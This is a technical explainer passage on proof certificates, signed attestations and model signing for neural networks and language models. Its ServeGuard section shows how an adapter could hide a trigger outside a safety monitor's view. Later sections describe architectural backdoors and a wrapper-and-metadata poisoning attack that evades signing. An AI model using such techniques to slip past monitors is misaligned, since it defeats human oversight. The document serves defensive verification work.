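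Imarabou is a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It calculates with exact numbers of any length, and its developers can prove theorems about the code in the language they wrote it in. This avoids a common gap in verified software, where the proof is about a mathematical model that differs slightly from the program itself.

Desmartin and colleagues proved three main things:

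- If Imarabou accepts the vector at a leaf, then the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution.
- The two cases of a ReLU split cover every possible solution.
- Marabou's rules for narrowing ranges are correct.

They have not yet combined these into a proof that the property is true whenever Imarabou accepts a whole tree. A bug in the code that walks through the tree could still make Imarabou accept a bad proof. This matters in practice because the proof checker for eBPF also looked simple but had 13 bugs.

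Imarabou also doesn't check that the proof is about the network in the model file. It checks the proof against the equations and bounds from the query that Marabou used. If Marabou misread the file, or if a dishonest producer supplied the equations of a safer network, Imarabou could correctly accept a proof about the wrong network. To bind the proof to the file by re-checking, a host would need another program that derives the equations and bounds from the received file. The trusted base would then include that program, Imandra and the compiler.

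Imarabou, the verified checker, gives extra assurance but is much slower than the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues tested both on 90 true properties of a network that steers a small robot. The C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds per proof and Imarabou about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Marabou averaged about 0.92 seconds to find each proof, so checking with Imarabou took over a hundred times as long as the search, although proof-carrying code relies on checking being the faster step.

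At that speed, the 90 proofs take a little over two and a half hours to check, which a host might accept for a model it will serve for months. Desmartin and colleagues expected exact arithmetic to slow the checking somewhat, but they believe much of the slowdown comes from data structures they chose to suit verification, and that faster ones may help.

An earlier version of the checker did better on a different test. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and that it finished every example in under 40 minutes. That version could also skip parts of a proof to save time, but a host using this option would have to trust the producer for those parts.

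### Exact fractions and fewer splits

*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a certificate format in which every number is a fraction. The weights in a model file are already fractions, because computers store them as whole multiples of powers of two. The checker can therefore do all its arithmetic exactly, even if the solver that found the certificate rounded its numbers.

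The format replaces each equation with two inequalities, so that the whole problem becomes A·v ≤ b. The certificate is a vector *y* that passes three tests:

- no entry of *y* is negative
- yᵀA = 0
- yᵀb < 0

Multiplying the inequalities by *y* and adding them gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right. No values of the variables can satisfy that, so the inequalities have no solution.

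A second kind of certificate proves that a new inequality, cᵀv ≤ τ, follows from the ones the host already has. The tests are the same except that yᵀA must equal cᵀ and yᵀb must be at most τ. A verifier can use this kind of certificate to justify a narrower range or to prove a safety property directly.

Gokavarapu combines these certificates with a standard way to avoid splitting. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the graph of its ReLU is a line with one bend. The smallest triangle that contains this graph has three straight sides:

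f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, and f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the toy network with a weight of 4, the triangle gives f₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, and the first neuron gives f₁ ≥ 2x₁ + x₂. Then

y = 4f₂ − f₁ ≤ 2(x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 2 + x₂ − 4x₁ ≤ 3

This proves the property without splitting. But the triangle also contains points that are not on the graph, and in deeper networks this slack can build up until the verifier has to split.

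One of Gokavarapu's examples has two neurons, f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), with inputs between 0 and 1. The claim is that f₁ + f₂ never exceeds 1/2. The triangles give f₁ ≤ x₁/4 and f₂ ≤ x₂/4. Adding these two inequalities to 1/4 times each of x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1/2. The certificate is the vector of multipliers, (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1), which anyone can check by hand.

The example also shows why a host has to check exactly which statement a certificate proves. A counterexample would have a sum strictly greater than 1/2, but the first kind of certificate handles only "at least" and "at most". Gokavarapu therefore uses it to show that the sum can't be 7/12 or more. The second kind of certificate is needed to rule out sums between 1/2 and 7/12.

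This format requires yᵀA to equal exactly 0. If a solver's rounding leaves a tiny remainder, the checker has to reject the certificate, so the producer must first convert the vector into suitable fractions. Marabou's format allows small remainders because every variable has a range, so a small remainder changes the maximum only slightly. For the original toy network, the vector (0.01, 0, 1) leaves a remainder but still gives a maximum of −1.97, which is a valid proof as long as the checker computes exactly.

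Gokavarapu also proves a limit on the size of each certificate. If a problem has *d* variables and no solution, some certificate uses at most *d* + 1 of the inequalities, however many there are in total. The toy network has seven variables, so a certificate needs at most eight inequalities. But *d* grows with the number of neurons, so a leaf in a network with a million neurons might still need millions of numbers, and the limit does not reduce the number of leaves.

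A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), addresses the leaves with a verifier that reuses what it has proved in one branch to close others. If a certificate shows that two neurons cannot both be on for any input in the region, the verifier can use it to close every branch in which both are on. The paper proves that this reuse is sound and outlines how to test the design on standard benchmarks. How much work this saves in practice will depend on how often branches fail for the same reason.

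Ladner and colleagues cite work on proofs by other groups. A 2025 paper by Elboher and colleagues covers producing proofs using abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler one that covers its behaviour. A 2026 paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer is about generating and checking verification proofs. Duong and Nguyen develop NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, so the leading tools may be getting closer to producing proofs.

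### How far verification reaches in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives a fairly good picture of what such tools can attempt. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | reworded versions of a sentence, and everything in a box around them, get the right class |
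| ACAS Xu | collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | ten rules about the advice for given ranges of aircraft states |
| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the class |
| TinyImageNet | image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | small pixel changes do not change the class |
| VGGNet16 | large image classifier | 138 million | small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values do not change the class |

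The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 problems and found counterexamples in another 1,182. Verification has therefore moved well beyond toy networks. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a large network can be manageable if only a few inputs vary. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have only two or three layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Their designers replaced one standard component to make the benchmark transformers easier to verify, and these classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

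In the safeNLP benchmark, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof applies only to inputs inside a specified box, so it does not cover a harmful paraphrase if the language model places it outside that box.

Verification also remains slow for networks trained specifically to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers. It timed out on 5% of the properties overall and on 14% of those for the hardest network. One of the six classifiers labeled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and robust for only 66% of them.

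Most of these properties also concern particular images. A proof that the digit classifier is robust around one scanned 1 covers only that scan and images close to it, and the bank's next cheque will probably fall outside that region. The bank would need a new proof for each cheque, or a bound such as *L* that applies to every image. Properties that cover a whole operating range are more useful to a host, because it can check them once. The ACAS Xu rules are of this type, and so are the properties in the cersyve benchmark, which require a controller's safety conditions to hold in every state within fixed limits. These controllers have only two to six inputs, so covering every case is much easier.

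The larger problem for a host is that the competition does not require certificates, so a tool that reports a property as true supplies no evidence. A tool that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it, with a small tolerance for rounding differences. If two tools disagree and the one claiming a counterexample does not produce it, the organisers accept the claim that the property is true.

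None of the 13 entrants' descriptions mentions producing checkable proofs, and Marabou did not compete. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal. So for now, users have to trust the tools that handle the largest networks, and the evidence for the most carefully verified checker comes from much smaller networks.

The gap could narrow. Many leading verifiers already calculate linear bounds and split on neurons, and Gokavarapu argues that they could export the multipliers behind those steps as certificates. The hard part may be the size of the proofs. A fast verifier can process very many branches on a graphics processor and discard each one once it is finished, but a proof has to keep a vector for every leaf.

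### A certificate for transformer blocks

These methods are far from being able to handle language models, so some researchers certify something weaker, as in *BlockCert* (2025). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its data through a stack of similar layers called blocks. BlockCert builds a more structured replacement for each block and issues a certificate. The certificate contains digests of the files and a limit on how much the replacement's output differs from the original's on a chosen set of prompts.

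It then uses a theorem, proved in Lean, to bound the error of the whole stack. Later blocks can magnify an error made by an earlier one. If replacement *i* is off by at most εᵢ, and each later block *j* can stretch a difference by a factor of at most Lⱼ, the final error is at most the sum, over all *i*, of εᵢ times the product of the factors Lⱼ for the blocks after *i*. This bound can grow quickly. With 12 blocks, each with an error of 0.001 and a factor of 2, it is about 4.1.

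The theorem holds for any input that satisfies its assumptions. But BlockCert measures the errors by running the blocks on particular prompts, and an unseen prompt may produce a larger error. The machine-checked proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the measured errors as given. The certificate is therefore good evidence about the tested prompts, but for new prompts it has the same weakness as the 100 random tests of the toy network. A Farkas certificate, by contrast, covers every input in its region.

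BlockCert's certificate also compares two models and doesn't show whether either behaves well. If the original gives dangerous advice in response to some prompt, a perfect replacement would give the same advice.

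## Attestations: trusting a signer, a secure processor or a cryptographic proof

Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so most of the evidence about them comes from tests. A host can repeat a test if it has the weights, the test questions and enough computing time, but it often lacks at least one of these. It then has to rely on somebody else's report, and needs an attestation to link that report to the file it received.

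### What an attestation contains

An attestation consists of a subject named by its digest, a claim of a stated type, and a signature over both. Suppose that Eastfield, an invented testing company, measures the accuracy of the bank's digit classifier. Its attestation might look like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | digits.onnx, digest 9f2c…41 | identifies the file |
| Claim type | accuracy result, version 1 | fixes the meaning of the fields below |
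| Test set | digest 77ab…e0 | identifies the 10,000 test images |
| Test program | digest c310…5d | identifies the code that computed the score |
| Result | "0.984" | gives the share of images classified correctly |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | lets the host reject old results |
| Signer | Eastfield's public key | tells the host which key to check against |
| Signature | a short value computed from all the fields above | ties them together |

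A real artifact usually has several files, in which case the subject can be the digest of a manifest that lists them all.

Including the claim type in the signed data prevents a developer from presenting one kind of result as another. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) defines one attestation for ordinary accuracy and another for accuracy on images that an attacker has altered. Both contain a model digest, a test-set digest and a number. Without the claim type, a developer could present a score of 98% on ordinary images as a score on altered ones.

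If the signature is valid and the digest matches, the host learns only that whoever holds Eastfield's private key made this claim about this exact file. Eastfield may have made a mistake, taken a bribe or lost its key. Even a true score can be misleading, for example if the developer trained the network on the test images.

The host therefore needs a policy that lists the claims it requires and whom it trusts to make each one. For the digit classifier, it might require an accuracy result of at least 0.98, on the test set with digest 77ab…e0, signed by Eastfield or one other named laboratory. If the policy didn't specify the test set, a developer could satisfy it by ordering a test on ten easy images. The policy should also require good results, not just reject bad ones, because a publisher can leave out an unfavorable attestation.

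### Running the test inside a secure processor

One way to rely less on Eastfield is to run the test in a trusted execution environment and have the processor sign the result. Duddu and colleagues built a system that does this with Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area of memory called an *enclave*. It works as follows:

1. The developer loads a short measuring program and its software libraries into an enclave. The processor computes a digest of this code, which serves as the enclave's identity.
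2. The program reads the model and the test set, hashing both as it reads them. Nobody can swap a file between the hashing and the test, because the program hashes the same data it uses.
3. The program computes the accuracy, and the processor signs a digest of the result together with the enclave's identity.
4. The host checks that the signature leads back to Intel, then looks up the enclave's identity in a list of approved programs and the claims each may make.

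The developer can no longer invent a score, but someone still has to read and approve the measuring program. Someone also has to confirm that the test-set digest belongs to a sensible test set, because the enclave would sign a perfect score even if the test set were only ten easy images.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time an accuracy test took. That figure excludes any slowdown from running inside the enclave, because the baseline ran there too. The largest model tested was an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters.

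In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address a harder case, in which the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. An enclave starts from a published software image and generates a fresh encryption key, and the processor signs a statement covering the image and the key. Each side checks the statement, then sends its data to the enclave encrypted to that key, without showing it to the other side. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with digests of the model, the test code and the questions.

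The researchers tried this on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, reduced to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
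| Graphics processor, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the cost of using an enclave as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost to the graphics processor's, both without an enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with graphics processors that support protected execution.

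The accuracy figures also show that signing a score does not make it less subject to chance. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A third run of the 4-bit model, on a processor with more cores, scored 48.6%, and the researchers attribute the small differences between these runs to random sampling of the model's words. A developer who can repeat the test could publish only the best run, and the attestation for that run would still be true. A public log prevents this only if it receives every run.

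Newer hardware makes larger models practical. *PAL\*M*, a preprint by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), combines Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. Its evidence covers the configuration of both chips. For training sets that are too large to keep in protected memory and that the program reads in random order, it uses a hash that the program can update one item at a time and whose result does not depend on the order of the items.

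All of these systems require trusting the hardware maker. Companies usually use protected processors to keep their data from a cloud provider, but here the developer may both own the machine and have a motive to cheat. Researchers have extracted signing keys from SGX, and anyone with such a key could sign any score without running a test. Duddu and colleagues leave this problem to the manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that each user can choose which maker to trust, but a single broken platform could then leak the weights and the questions.

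### Proving the score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. A *zkSNARK* is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) present what they call the first end-to-end demonstration for arbitrary models.

The developer converts the model into a *circuit*, a long list of equations that hold only if every step of the computation is correct. The developer then runs the model normally on each test question and, for each one, produces a proof that some weights with digest H(W) give that output for that input. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that they all contain the same digest, and work out the score. The digest acts as a *commitment*, which fixes the weights without revealing them.

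If the developer publishes every output, a competitor could train a copy of the model on them. The developer can instead produce a further proof that reveals only the final score. But publishing the outputs lets outsiders look for problems that the average hides, such as a face-recognition model that scores well overall but does much worse on women or people with darker skin.

The main obstacle is the cost:

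| Model | Parameters | Time to produce one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network (CNN) | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Small text network (LSTM) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

The transformer needs a separate proof for each token (a word or part of one) it generates. A test of 500 questions with one-token answers would take about 16 days on one machine. Several machines could share the work, but each would have to hold a 219-gigabyte key. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as this transformer.

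Those figures are now old, and other proof systems do better. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) cites one from 2024 that takes minutes to prove a run of a slimmed-down GPT-2, a far larger model. Still, Schnabl and colleagues judged in 2025 that this kind of proof was orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. For now, secure hardware is probably the only practical way for a developer to prove a large language model's benchmark score.

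South and colleagues' method also requires some trust, even though it produces a proof. The circuit uses rounded whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different computation from the original model's. The software that builds the circuit may contain bugs. And the proof doesn't make a poor benchmark any more informative.

### A proof that ships with an adapter

Dahlem and Vieira make proofs require much less computation by proving a fact about the weights rather than about a run of the model. They consider adapters from publishers the host doesn't trust. The host runs a safety monitor, a program that reads some of the model's internal numbers and checks them for signs of an attack. A malicious adapter could respond to a signal hidden in numbers the monitor doesn't read.

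Suppose the internal state has three numbers and the monitor M reads only the first two, so its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The adapter is the matrix product B·A, where A determines what it reads from the state and B determines what it writes back. If A is (2, −1, 5), the adapter responds to the third number, and an attacker can hide a trigger in that number. If A is (2, −1, 0), the adapter responds only to numbers the monitor also reads.

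In general, the adapter is confined to what the monitor reads if there is a matrix C such that

A = C·M

For any hidden signal δ, the monitor's reading M·δ is zero, so the adapter's response, B·C·M·δ, is also zero. In the example, C is (2, −1). No choice of C can produce the 5, because both rows of M end in zero. Like a Farkas certificate, this argument covers every input.

Scanning finished adapters for hidden channels does not work, because adapters without hidden channels also have weight in the unmonitored directions. In the GPT-2 layers that Dahlem and Vieira studied, the basic monitor misses 640 of 768 directions. An ordinary trained adapter had 88% of its weight in those directions, and a random one had 91%. The publisher therefore has to train the adapter in the form C·M from the start. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, adapters trained this way kept 98–99% of the usual benefit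 of fine-tuning, even when the monitor read only a quarter of the directions.

The publisher commits to A and C, then proves in zero knowledge that A − C·M is zero. The proof multiplies this difference by ten random vectors and checks that each result is zero. A hash of the commitment determines the vectors, so the publisher cannot choose an A to suit them. With the bad adapter above, the difference is (0, 0, 5), which passes a single test only if the vector's third entry is 0. The chance of that is about 1 in 8,000, and the chance of passing all ten tests is about 1 in 2¹³⁰.

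The proofs for adapters on all 12 layers of GPT-2 took 555 seconds to produce and 4.1 seconds to check, and they fit in 70 kilobytes. These figures cover only the *value path*, the part of each attention layer that determines what information passes from one word to another. An adapter that changed other parts of the network would need separate guarantees for them.

A host that has the adapter doesn't need the zero-knowledge proof to rule out the hidden channel, since it can check A = C·M directly. The proof is for people who never see A, such as a regulator or the host's customers. Before loading the adapter, the host runs a separate admission check. It computes M from the public base model, checks the equation using exact integer arithmetic, and checks that A and C match the publisher's commitment. The admission check combines binding by re-checking with a form of binding by digest, and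 takes about 15 seconds for all of GPT-2.

The guarantee is much narrower than "no backdoor". Dahlem and Vieira demonstrate this with an adapter that passes both the proof and the admission check, yet shifts the model's output seven times as much on a trigger phrase as on other text. The adapter acts through directions that the monitor reads, so the host depends on the monitor to detect the shift. The proof also covers only what the adapter adds, and the base model may respond to hidden signals by itself.

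The ServeGuard preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its code is due for release only after a venue accepts the paper. A proof assistant has checked the basic algebra but not the cryptographic argument. Even so, ServeGuard seems to be the closest so far to proof-carrying code for part of a language model, mainly because the property is simple enough to write as one equation.

### A gate that enforces the claims

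Attestations protect nobody if the host also loads files that lack them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a check that every artifact must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys with it. The gate checks two groups of claims. *Training claims* cover how the artifact was made, including the data, code, software versions and settings. *Release claims* cover what it contains and how to use it safely, including the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions it needs.

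Publishers write the training claims in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software, and sign them with Sigstore, a free signing service. Each claim includes the artifact's digest. The gate checks the signatures, rejects file formats that can run code while loading, and scans the files for malware. It then allows the artifact, blocks it or quarantines it for human review, and records the reasons.

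Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model and tokenizer from a public hub, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the files and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or convert the files to a safer format. If the organisation loads the model in an isolated test machine and sees it contact an unknown server, the gate blocks the model.

Nobody has yet shown how well this works. The four-page position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless artifacts, which matters at least as much because a gate that quarantined everything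 would score 100% on coverage.

False alarms could well be the main problem. So few publishers on Hugging Face sign their models that a gate that blocks unsigned models would stop nearly everything on the hub. When there is no trustworthy record of origin, Tan and colleagues' gate falls back on scanning and safe loading, and it quarantines the artifact if the evidence is still insufficient. This is more practical, but they acknowledge that neither scanning nor safe loading will find a subtle backdoor in the weights.

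### A proposed chain from training data to answers

The gate would be easier to run if publishers all described their models in the same way. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a common format with five linked records:

- a Merkle root covering the training documents
- a signature on the weights
- a record linking any quantized version to the original
- a deployment record that ties a signing key to the running model
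- a signature on each answer

Each record contains a digest of the one before, so an auditor can start from an answer and work back to the training data. A publisher could also prove that a particular document was in the training set without revealing the others.

The links show that the records belong together, but not that they are true. In Sharif's sample training record, the publisher fills in the fields stating that all the documents are licensed and that a screen for poisoned data flagged none of them. A publisher could also train on a document it left out of the Merkle tree. One of the threats the proposal lists is a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but that provider holds the key that signs the answers and could keep naming the old model's digest. Preventing this would take evidence from secure hardware, and the deployment record has a field for it.

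The proposal is an *Internet-Draft*, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual draft, meaning Sharif submitted it himself and no IETF working group has adopted it. Its first page is marked "Standards Track" only because he hopes it will become a standard. This version expired on 2 October 2026. It is useful as a list of what a full chain would have to record, but a host should not treat it as a standard.

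### The methods compared

| Method | What it establishes | What remains in the trusted base | Cost | Largest model shown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain signed claim | the key's holder made this claim about this file | the signer's honesty, competence and key security | hashing the file, plus under a second | Llama-3.1-405B (signing only) | established practice |
| Test in an enclave, Duddu and colleagues | an approved program computed this score from this model and test set | Intel, the measuring program, whoever vouches for the test set | up to 0.35% on top of running in the enclave | 14.7 million parameters | published at CODASPY 2025 |
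| Confidential audit, Schnabl and colleagues | the same, with weights and questions kept secret | Amazon's hardware, the enclave image, the auditor's test | 2.2 times an ordinary processor, about 48 times a graphics processor | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits | carries an ICML 2025 footer |
| Zero-knowledge test, South and colleagues | hidden weights with this digest gave these outputs | the cryptography and its setup, the circuit software, the choice of test | 2,781 seconds per token for the largest model | 250,000 parameters | **unreviewed preprint** |
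| Zero-knowledge proof about an adapter, Dahlem and Vieira | the adapter's value path reads nothing outside the monitor's view | the cryptography and its setup, the base model, the monitor | 555 seconds to prove, 4.1 seconds to check | adapters for GPT-2 | **unreviewed preprint** |
| Promotion gate, Tan and colleagues | the artifact's claims and scans satisfy the host's policy | the signers, the scanners, the policy | not measured | none | position paper, FSE 2026 companion volume |
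| Lifecycle chain, Sharif | the signed records refer to one another | the publisher and its keys | not measured | none | **unreviewed individual draft**, expired |

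## Which files make up the model that a certificate is about

Eastfield's attestation for the digit classifier named a single file, digits.onnx, which holds both the network's weights and its structure. A language model usually comes as a folder of files, and the host adds its own software to run them. If the host checks only the weights' digest, the model it serves may behave quite differently from the tested one.

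### The parts of a served language model

| Part | What it does | How changing it alone can alter the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | hold the numbers learned in training | any change here also changes the weights' digest |
| Graph or model code | determines which calculations use the weights | an added branch can replace the normal output for certain inputs |
| Tokenizer | converts text into the numbers the network reads, and back again | if the entries for "yes" and "no" change places, a model that would have answered yes prints no |
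| Chat template | turns a conversation into a single string | an added instruction reaches the model with every question |
| Generation settings | control how the system picks each token from the model's scores | unlikely tokens can become more common |
| Adapter | adds a small set of weights to the existing ones | the combined model may stop refusing requests that the original refused |
| Runtime library | carries out the calculations | a new version may use different default settings |

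Changes to the graph can be as serious as changes to the weights. Google (2025) warns of architectural backdoors, which add behaviour that only specific inputs trigger.

Even an ordinary setting can invalidate a test result. Most systems pick each token at random, using probabilities that depend on the model's scores divided by a number called the *temperature*. Suppose that only two first tokens are likely: one that begins a refusal, with a score of 2, and one that begins an answer, with a score of 1. At temperature T, the probability of a refusal is

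e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

This is 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at a temperature of 2. A laboratory could truthfully report 88% while a host with the same weights gets 62%.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing covers the whole folder

To cover all the files at once, a publisher can sign a manifest, which lists each file with its digest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI recommends it. Signing works roughly as follows:

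1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file. It can hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors can share the work.
2. It lists each file's path with its digest and puts the list in a canonical form, with a fixed order and layout. Otherwise, two people could list identical files in different orders and end up with different manifests.
3. It places the list in an in-toto statement and signs the statement.
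4. It saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

The tool can also hash the finished list to produce a *root hash*, a single digest that identifies the entire artifact.

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but anyone who steals the key can then sign anything as that publisher. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes an alternative. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate confirming the publisher's identity. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log.

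The host then makes four checks:

- The certificate comes from Sigstore's authority and names the expected person or organisation.
- The key in the certificate matches the signature on the statement.
- The log contains an entry for this signature, made while the certificate was valid.
- The digests of the files on disk match those in the manifest.

The host has to specify whose signature it expects, because anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate, and a host that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. In IBM's *signature verification* instructions, for example, users check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

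The log can't stop someone who takes over IBM's account from signing a malicious model, but it keeps a public record of the signature, so IBM can discover the takeover if it checks. *model-signing 1.1.1*, the description that comes with the signing tool, calls for signers to monitor the log for this reason.

The time of signing also matters, because a signature can't reveal earlier tampering. CoSAI wants publishers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, since an insider could change the model in between. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication, which protects users only from later changes.

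CoSAI treats signing the files as the first of three levels of maturity. At the second, publishers link each model's signature to the signatures of the models and data it came from. At the third, they add structured claims about the model's properties and how they made it, which a host can check automatically against its policy.

### Missing and extra files

If a file on the manifest is missing, verification should normally fail. In a demonstration, Red Hat signed a small IBM language model and then deleted its configuration file. When Red Hat ran the check again, the tool reported a mismatch.

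CoSAI's one exception is that a host may check only the files it uses. Hubs often store the same weights in several formats, and a host that needs one format has no reason to download the rest. The exception is reasonable as long as the host checks every file its loading program will open.

Extra files are easier to overlook. Many loading programs search the folder for files with particular names, so an added template or adapter may take effect even though every signed file is intact. By default, the OMS tool makes a new manifest of the folder and rejects the model if it differs from the signed manifest, which catches both added and deleted files. But Sigstore's *Releases* page lists a newer option to ignore unsigned files. A host would be safer copying only the signed files into an empty folder and loading the model from there.

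The publisher can also deliberately omit files, such as a README, from the manifest. The host should make sure that its loading program never reads them.

### What happens when only the weights are signed

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker republishes a genuine model with changes to two other files: the *wrapper*, a script that prepares prompts and formats replies, and a metadata file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper alters the model's replies only when the two files match in a hidden way, so a scanner that inspects each file separately is likely to miss the attack. The researchers made only harmless changes to the replies, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer.

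They tried this with 15 models, some available only through a company's online service. Without a defence, the altered text appeared in 90% to 100% of replies. When they used Sigstore to verify the model but left the wrapper and metadata unsigned, the text still appeared in 73% to 82% of replies.

Signing the weights does not give even partial protection, because a signature on the weights cannot remove a banner that a separate script adds later. Arif and colleagues attribute all rates below 100% to the way other software formats, reads or filters the replies, and they classify partial signing as failing to block the attack. The number of models also adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the malicious code runs outside the model.

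An accuracy test would not reveal much either. On a benchmark for classifying sentences as positive or negative, accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%. A host could therefore rerun the test, get nearly the attested score and still serve altered replies.

The attack fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the host verifies all of it when running the model, because the altered files no longer match the manifest. Arif and colleagues infer this from how signatures work and did not measure it. The inference is sound if the host also checks who signed, since the attacker could otherwise sign the altered bundle with their own key.

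They tested a filter that compares the wrapper in use with a trusted digest. If the two differ, the filter blocks the wrapper and falls back to a neutral display. It also records which wrapper handled each reply, so an auditor can investigate later. In a controlled test, the filter stopped the attack, added less than 0.5% to the response time and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The filter is useful to a host whose wrapper changes after release, but somebody still has to decide which wrapper to trust.

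### The same numbers in different files

Two files with different digests can produce the same model. A weights file typically stores many *tensors*, which are named arrays of numbers, and two files can store the same tensors in a different order. The loading program finds each tensor by name, so it builds the same model from either file. But the digests differ, so a host that binds by digest will reject one of them.

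Hashing each tensor separately would solve this. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation mentions the possibility, but the tool currently hashes only whole files or pieces of files. A tensor's digest would also have to cover its name, shape and number format. For example, the same six numbers can fill a grid of two rows and three columns or one of three rows and two columns, but the network would use the two grids differently.

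Large models raise a similar problem because publishers split, or *shard*, the weights across several files. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 gigabytes and doesn't accept any larger than 50 gigabytes. If a host splits the weights differently to suit its own machines, their values stay the same but the old manifest no longer matches the files.

Sharding is also a good reason to sign the manifest rather than each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the first half of one version with the second half of another, and both halves would pass the signature check. A signed manifest prevents this because it lists the files that belong together.

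If a host binds a certificate to a model by re-checking the proof, the order of the tensors and their division into files don't matter, because they don't change the statement to be proved.

### An adapter that joins the model at load time

When a model uses adapters, every file may match its digest even though nobody has tested the model that the files form together. Many hosts keep one base model in memory and add a different adapter for each customer. The combined weights then exist only in memory, and no publisher has signed them.

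The result also depends on how the host combines the base model and the adapter. Suppose a weight in the base model is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.3, giving 1.3. If the host doubles the adapter's strength, the weight becomes 1.6. An attestation about the combination therefore has to name the base model, the adapter and the settings for joining them.

A host with few adapters can merge each one into the base model, save the result as a new file and test that file. With 100 adapters, the host has 100 merged models to test, and another 4,950 if customers can use any two adapters together.

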